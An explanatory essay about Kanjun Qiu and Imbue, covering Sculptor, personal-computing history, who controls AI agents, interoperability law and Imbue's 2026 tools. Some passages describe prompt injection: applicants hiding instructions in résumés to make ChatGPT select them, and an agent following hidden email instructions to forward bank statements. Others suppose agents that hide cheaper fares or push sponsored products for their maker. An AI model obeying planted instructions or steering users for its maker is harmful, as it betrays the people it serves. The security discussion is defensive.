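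Sculptor has since changed a good deal. Imbue's *Sculptor*, the current product page, describes a free, open-source app that gives each agent a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project. The original page promised parallel agents "without the hassle of git worktrees". A worktree stops agents from overwriting one another's edits, but unlike a container it does not by itself keep them out of the rest of the computer. The code repository for Imbue's *Sculptor* includes ready-made routines that follow Qiu's argument closely. In one, the agent questions the user and writes a specification before any code. In another, it asks how to reproduce a bug, writes tests that fail because of it, and then makes them pass.

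The product page also advertises that Sculptor "works with any model, any provider". Further down, Imbue lists five Claude models as available from the start, offers other providers through an experimental setting, and tells users they need a paid Claude plan. It also promises that "your data never leaves your machine", but code that an agent sends to Claude does leave, because Claude runs on remote servers.

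Sculptor is a tool for programmers, as Qiu had said its first version would be, and a doctor would struggle with its branches and worktrees. It can't show whether most people want to shape their own software, but it does show how hard delegation is to avoid. In the Hacker News thread, an early tester who knew some of the Imbue team described cooking dinner while Sculptor built features for his language-learning app, then coming back to see what it had made. He spent his time reviewing code instead of writing it. Qiu replied that this was what Imbue had hoped to enable. It sounds a lot like handing work to an assistant, although he handed over one feature at a time and checked the results.

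Another commenter in thejash's thread predicted that Anthropic would build or buy a tool like Sculptor and that "the rest will be dead". Anthropic redesigned its Claude Code desktop app for parallel agents in April 2026. Imbue's staff still use Sculptor every day, but Anthropic, which makes the model, now offers Sculptor's original selling point itself.

### Did interfaces make the computer personal?

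Qiu supports her view with the history of the personal computer. In the 1960s, she says, people expected that computing would be done on terminals connected to huge shared machines. Then a small group at Xerox PARC invented the mouse, windows, files and folders, which made computers understandable and led to the personal computer. Early buyers' neighbours thought it was a toy, but people found creative uses for it. She believes that AI is at the shared-machine stage, and that someone has to invent the equivalent of the desktop.

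Parts of this account are wrong. Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute, not PARC, invented the mouse in the 1960s and showed it to the public in 1968. Computers had files before PARC opened in 1970, and the shared machines were mostly ordinary mainframes rather than supercomputers. PARC's achievement was to combine a mouse, overlapping windows and a graphical screen in the Alto, a computer for one person, in 1973. Engelbart's demonstration also complicates Qiu's argument, because it ran on a time-shared computer that was still centralised despite its advanced interface.

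Cheap hardware mattered at least as much. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and by 1977 Apple was selling the Apple II for $1,298. It had no mouse or windows. The Star, Xerox's commercial successor to the Alto, had both, but it cost over $16,000 when it came out in 1981 and sold poorly. IBM's first personal computer, released the same year, used typed commands and was a great success. Millions of people owned a computer before graphical interfaces became common.

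Qiu told Latent Space in 2023 that computers didn't have enough memory for software until the microchips of the 1970s. That is too strong, since computers were running stored programs by the late 1940s, but she was right that chips made memory cheap.

The history does support her belief that people will program if the tool suits them. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, came out for the Apple II in 1979, and accountants who would never have called themselves programmers bought the machine to run it. VisiCalc needed a clever idea and a cheap computer, but nothing from PARC. Qiu told Litt she had heard that Excel, a descendant of VisiCalc, was perhaps the only successful programming tool for ordinary users.

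The model is the costly part of an AI system, and a person using Sculptor with Claude is still using something like a 1960s terminal, because the editor runs on their own computer while the model runs on someone else's. Albrecht wants the language model to eventually be open too. A good model that runs on a computer people can afford would be closer to the Apple II than any interface would.

### Who makes software now

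By early 2026, coding agents were ordinary tools for professionals. Stanford's *Code Generation with LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, calls them "production-ready". There is less evidence about everyone else. In Platformer's *The case for making your own apps*, a journalist describes making an archive app that is now used every week and a to-do list that is "totally unnecessary and lots of fun". Thomas Paul Mann of Raycast, which makes a tool for launching apps and commands, argued there that growing companies keep adding features to a program until it gets worse. Qiu makes a similar complaint about the doctor's software. Mann has predicted that within three years up to half the software on a person's computer will be home-made. He sells tools for making such software, so his forecast deserves some caution.

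Amjad Masad, who runs the app-building company Replit, told Platformer that in three years people would use fewer apps and more agents. He admitted that this might undermine his own business, which makes his view more interesting than Mann's. If he is right, an agent will often write a small program for one job, run it and throw it away. That would confirm Qiu's claim that agents work by writing code, but it would leave the user with no lasting program to modify. The big developers are building products for delegation. In August 2026 Anthropic made Claude available to all its customers as an agent inside the Chrome browser, and gave Cowork, its agent for general office work, its own browser.

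Qiu told Masters of Scale that many people would probably go on using software made by others, "and that's okay". She said it would still take "quite a bit of skill" to build an email bot that sorts messages exactly as its owner would. She compared programmers to painters, who have to learn how paint behaves even though somebody else manufactures it. Litt, who wrote a doctorate on modifying software, also doesn't want to modify most of his own most of the time. The sensible version of Qiu's idea is that people should be able to change a program when it gets in their way, which can be valuable even if they seldom do it.

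When el Kaliouby suggested that Imbue needed a different word, Qiu agreed that "agent" was the wrong term and said that nobody would be talking about agents in ten years, or by 2035. Imbue has used the word itself, saying that it is building towards an "open agent ecosystem" and that agents are starting to make decisions for people and represent them.

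## Who does Qiu think should control AI agents?

Qiu argues that people should own their AI agents and be able to change them, because whoever controls an agent gains power over the people who rely on it. From 2025 on, her main subject was that an agent acting for a person may not act in that person's interest.

### Why control matters

Qiu's favourite example is her phone. On Decoder in October 2025, she said she needed to detox from it, and that if she had to detox from her sofa, she would get a different one. The problem is that other people make the phone's apps and continue to control them. They decide what appears on the screen and when the phone buzzes, and many of them earn more the longer she looks. In the transcript Imbue published, she calls social media feeds "the first AI agent", because they have been choosing what people see for years and give them hardly any say.

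Whoever controls an AI agent has more ways to steer its users than whoever controls a feed. A feed only selects what users see, while an agent may also read their messages, remember their worries and spend their money. If a user asks for a flight to Boston and one airline pays the agent's maker a commission, the agent can leave a rival's cheaper fare off its list without the user ever knowing.

In her May 2025 essay *Empowering humans in the age of AI*, Qiu applied this reasoning to her own company. Imbue had assumed that agents automating people's computer tasks would "naturally distribute power". It then realized that the maker of such an agent would control its decisions, and might use it to push sponsored products, access private data or manipulate users' emotions. The machine she had hoped for in 2023, which would pay the bills, had the same weakness. Few chief executives publish such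 an admission, although by then she had a different product to offer.

Qiu wanted people to make and control their own tools. She would have liked an agent that followed local ballot measures and an app that protected her grandmother from scam calls in Chinese. She also thought such tools would help people who stayed on the big platforms. If users can build their own interface to Twitter, Twitter has to treat them better to keep them. As with competition in general, this can work even if few people leave, as long as enough of them could. But on Imbue's podcast she admitted to Matt Boulos, the company's head of policy, that making software easier to build doesn't remove network effects. Someone who built a better social network in an afternoon would still need their friends to join it.

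Her view reflects a larger fear that if machines do most paid work, their owners will gain power and wage earners will lose it. Qiu thinks the loss would be political too, because a government that depends on its people's taxes has more reason to treat them well than one that depends on oil. She told Boulos that in the long run everyone would have to own something that produces for them, but added, "I'm not sure how to get there." Owning an agent may not be enough, because if everyone has a similar one, its work will be cheap, and most of the income may go to whoever owns something scarcer, such as chips or land.

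She also worries that people who are well looked after will be harmed by their dependence. Wright's interview with her in January 2025 has chapters on a "Wall-E world" and "The road to AI serfdom". In the film *WALL-E*, machines attend to humans who have grown too passive to walk. Talking to Boulos, she described a similar future in which people are fed and housed but "infantilized". She cited a study by Lisa Kahn as evidence that powerlessness does lasting harm. In that study, graduates who started work during a recession still earned less long afterwards than those who graduated slightly later. The study measured pay, so it is weak evidence about powerlessness.

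### The "iOS of AI"

Decoder's guest host, Hayden Field, interviewed Qiu in the week OpenAI let apps such as Spotify, Zillow and Booking.com run inside ChatGPT. Qiu compared this to the iPhone's operating system, calling it "kind of like the iOS of AI". People would reach everything else through one interface, and its owner would set the terms. She feared another walled garden, a platform whose owner decides what runs on it and makes it hard to leave. She cited the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses the word "enshittification" for the usual sequence in which a platform treats its users well until they are locked in and then treats them worse.

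Qiu expected OpenAI's tools to have plenty of safeguards, and she found it exciting that a grocery chain could ask an agent why ice cream sales were down. But she distinguished empowerment, being able to do more, from control, deciding the terms on which one does it. An agent built on OpenAI's platform runs on OpenAI's servers and is subject to OpenAI's rules and fees. She compared this to renting, where a tenant may live more comfortably than an owner but the landlord can change the lease.

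Imbue had just experienced this on a small scale. When it tried to register Sculptor with Apple's App Store, Apple banned the company. Getting the ban lifted took several days and "a lot of internal strings at Apple". Qiu called the example trivial. It was for Imbue, but a developer who knew nobody at Apple would not have had that help.

Qiu and Field also discussed Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI-generated video. Qiu's friends at OpenAI had told her it was meant to bring people joy, and she believed them. But she found it hard to trust a company that wants both to create joy and to maximise engagement. She expected many users to end up feeling about Sora as they do about TikTok after watching for three hours without meaning to. Field suggested that in a way OpenAI wasn't responsible for what people did with a video once it left the platform, but Qiu thought that in a way it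 was.

Field's last story was about employers using AI to screen applications. Some applicants now hide instructions to the AI in their résumés, and a British recruiter had found one telling ChatGPT to select the applicant as exceptionally well qualified. Qiu had run a recruiting company and seen people try to game systems whose workings they could not see. Applicants can tell a human recruiter that there has been a misunderstanding, but they have nobody to tell when an algorithm rejects them. She said people affected by such decisions should be able to understand them and change how they are made.

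That goes too far for hiring. People can reasonably choose what goes into their own news feeds, but applicants who could change an employer's screening rules would let themselves through. Applicants need an explanation and a way to appeal, which Qiu also asked for. She also suggested giving applicants their own AI tools, pointing out that an automated video interview saves the company time but saves the applicant none. But if applicants automate their side too, employers will get many more applications and screen them more strictly, which continues what she called a "war of attrition".

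### Lawless spaces and the right to send an agent

Boulos, a lawyer and computer scientist, calls much of the digital world a "lawless space" because nobody has extended people's offline rights to it. If a stranger stood beside a restaurant table writing down the conversation, the diners would have him thrown out. Visitors to a website that records every click don't react this way because they can't see it happening. Boulos says that even he doesn't think about tracking when he opens a page. Companies also have a financial reason to collect the data, since they can store it cheaply and sell it at a profit.

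Qiu took from Boulos the idea of "resistibility", or how well people can resist rules that do not serve them. Boulos imagined a lender whose algorithm constantly rewrites its own criteria and sometimes refuses a loan just to gather data. Applicants don't know they were part of an experiment, so they can't object to it. Qiu says people in that position have "no legibility, no levers".

Imbue's preferred legal remedy is interoperability, which would let people move their data between services and use a service through any tool they like, including an agent. Boulos compared using an agent to asking a friend to buy bananas. A supermarket can't insist that customers shop in person, but online services routinely impose this kind of rule. Qiu gave the example of LinkedIn, which forbids her to use a bot or let someone else use her account.

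The comparison leaves out some good reasons for refusing. A friend buys one bunch of bananas, but an agent can open thousands of profiles in an hour, and most of what it reads on LinkedIn is about other people. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a quiz app that Facebook had allowed onto its platform. Most of those users were friends of the people who had taken the quiz. A right to bring in outside software therefore needs rules about other people's data as well as the user's own.

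As Boulos wrote in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (2025), that scandal prompted the first draft of the ACCESS Act, the main American bill in this area. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had reintroduced it with a co-sponsor from each party. The bill would make large platforms build interfaces that let a user's chosen agent examine the personal data the platforms hold and potentially have it removed. This is narrower than a general right to use LinkedIn through a bot. Boulos said some state bills came closer to that general right, and Utah had passed a law of this kind for social media earlier that year. In December 2025 Americans still had no federal right to stop data brokers from selling their data, and platforms could use their terms of service to keep agents out. Amazon was blocking ChatGPT and other AI tools, and Salesforce had changed its terms to stop outside companies such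 as Glean from using data in Slack, its workplace chat service.

European law is stronger. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give users free, continuous access to their own data and to let an outside company collect it for them. Boulos praised the Act for recognising that such platforms hold a kind of private governing power.

Boulos doubts that existing American law can stop platforms from blocking outside tools. Antitrust law deals with abuses by monopolies, but small platforms block outside tools too. Discrimination law protects particular groups, while the platforms shut everybody out alike. Qiu often blames monopoly, but if Boulos is right, breaking up the largest companies would leave much of the problem in place.

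An access law would also help OpenAI at least as much as Imbue. Boulos's example of a blocked agent is ChatGPT, which its users rent. Boulos (2025), in *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents*, announced that Imbue had joined Anthropic, Intuit and four other companies in a group to shape policy on agents. Anthropic has good reason to want its agents allowed on other companies' websites, but interoperability law does not determine whether people own those agents.

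### The open agent ecosystem

In January 2026 Imbue began letting small teams choose and run their own open projects, in support of what it called "open software, open agents, and open data". Albrecht told the staff that the push to ship Sculptor had burned people out and made them lose sight of the company's purpose.

Qiu gave the public version that spring, in opening remarks that Imbue published on 11 April. She described Imbue as a "fairly radical AI company" building an open agent ecosystem to "combat monopoly power in tech". In such an ecosystem, people own their agents and no single company controls them. She said the goal was to raise the share of the world's people who can use agents "fully aligned to them", perhaps with their data stored locally.

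She had explained the urgency at another Imbue event early that month. Sandbox Labs AI's *Field report from Imbue’s Hayes Valley office, San Francisco* (2026), by an independent attendee, quotes her as saying that agents are "much more intimate than software" because they know what she is worried about and which relationships concern her. Her guest, Harrison Chase, runs LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. He thought the strongest lock-in would come from an agent's memory, meaning everything it has learned about how its user works. If a company keeps that memory behind its own interface, users who change agents have to start again.

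Chase's remedy was to keep an agent's memory in ordinary files, so that the user can hand it to another agent running another model. He said most people's agents keep their core memory as a single piece of text that they add to over time. He had recently lost his own assistant's memory when an account migration deleted it, and he hated starting over. The assistant ran on LangChain's own product, so his problem was the lack of a backup, but a copy on his own computer would have helped with that too.

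By June, Qiu was making the case to Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger on *Possible*. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Kanjun Qiu*, she warned that AI could concentrate economic and political power, and favoured tools that people can inspect and adapt on their own machines. A user who can look inside a tool, or ask someone else to, doesn't have to take its maker's word for what it does.

In her April remarks, Qiu also predicted that agents would start making decisions for people and representing them by the end of the year. That has happened, though she predicted only a start, and even filling in a form for somebody involves small decisions. When Qiu spoke, Chase's assistant was already sorting his email and drafting replies, but he still approved every message before it went out. At the same event, Albrecht said agents could be "really good at running Enron" in answer to a question about whether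 they could run a whole company.

Qiu promised "a lot of tools" over the following months, and Imbue had already released several. The list below is based on Imbue's blog and *Imbue*, AI Engineer's profile of the company.

| Release | Announced in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Latchkey | 27 February | Lets an agent use a person's online accounts without seeing the login details |
| Vet | 5 March | Looks for mistakes in coding agents' work |
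| Offload | 17 March | Speeds up software tests by running them on many machines at once |
| Keystone | 25 March | Works out how to get a software project running |
| mngr | 2 April | Runs hundreds of coding agents in parallel |
| Bouncer | 8 April | Removes unwanted posts from a Twitter feed |
| Blueprint | 28 April | Plans larger coding jobs |
| Catalyst | Date not given | Runs experiments to improve code, algorithms and models |

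Nearly all of these are for programmers. The exception is Bouncer, which comes closest to what Qiu described in her May 2025 essay. The user types in what to remove, such as a topic or a tone like "arrogance", and a language model checks each post for it. According to Imbue's *Bouncer* (2026), Twitter's own algorithm also gradually changes what it offers based on which posts the user no longer looks at. Bouncer gives people some real control over a feed they did not design, but it can only remove posts from the ones Twitter chooses.

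### How much can people own?

Qiu and her colleagues have raised some of the best objections themselves. The most obvious is that users don't control the model. Imbue announced mngr as a way to run "hundreds of Claudes", and an agent that relies on Claude stops working if Anthropic cuts off access or the user can't pay. Owning the software around the model still helps, because the owner can switch suppliers. Imbue publishes add-ons that connect mngr to other developers' coding agents and to virtual machines on the user's own computer.

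Bouncer gets further because it uses Gemma, a model Google trained and lets anyone download. Google cannot take back a copy that is already on somebody's laptop. Imbue at first ran the model in its own data centre, so users still depended on a company's servers, but Imbue's *Bouncer* listing in Chrome's store now offers a smaller version that runs on the laptop. Sorting tweets is an easy job for a model. For harder work, Chase expected downloadable models always to trail the best ones, but thought they were becoming good enough for agents that run now and then to check something. People may also choose downloadable models to save money. Albrecht mentioned an estimate that running one leading model non-stop in its fast mode would cost $700,000 to $800,000 a year.

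Security is harder. Willison, the programmer, calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can access private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. Any two of these are manageable, but an agent with all three may follow hidden instructions in a stranger's email to forward the user's bank statements. A personal assistant needs all three to be much use. A large company can at least pay a team to watch for such attacks, but a person running a home-made agent can't.

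Latchkey is Imbue's partial answer. When an agent wants to use an online service, it sends a request without a password or key. Latchkey, running on the user's computer, adds the key and passes the request on. Product Hunt's *Latchkey* page says that it stores the keys encrypted and keeps them out of chat transcripts. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't steal the key from it, but may still get it to make a harmful request, and Latchkey will add the key to that too. In May, Imbue announced finer controls over which requests an agent may make. Someone still has to choose sensible settings, which most people have never had to think about.

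Distributing power also has a drawback that Qiu tends to pass over when she argues for ownership. The first danger of AI she listed for Boulos was that it would strengthen people who want to do damage. One remedy she gave was to keep power away from them, for example with laws that make companies check who their customers are. Such checks are much harder to apply to software that anyone can copy and run at home. Her other remedy was to make the world more resilient, for instance by inventing a universal antiviral drug. This fits an open ecosystem much better but would take far longer.

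Qiu says people often tell her that they don't want to modify their software and are "perfectly well served" already. She came to think that modification was only a means, and that her real principle was that "software should not control me, ever". Boulos replied that people say they're content because the platforms have narrowed what they can imagine choosing. That may be true of some of them, but the same argument could be used to dismiss anyone who says they're satisfied. He was more convincing about start-ups, since users can't miss products that nobody was able to build. He said many start-ups never got far enough to fight for access because the platforms' rules made their products impossible.

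Imbue also has investors, who presumably expect a return. "We're a company, we're in this game," Boulos said, while warning listeners about the stories AI investors tell. Qiu argues that people are generally fine and incentives are the problem, and this argument must apply to her too. Open licences give users some protection. Imbue released mngr under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, so users could keep developing their own version if the company acted against their interests.

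The licence does not cover how Imbue will make money. On Decoder, Qiu proposed "Common Source", under which users could change a program's code and its maker would still get paid. She said volunteers write free software and companies make money from it without paying them. She wanted something in between, but said "that doesn't exist today".
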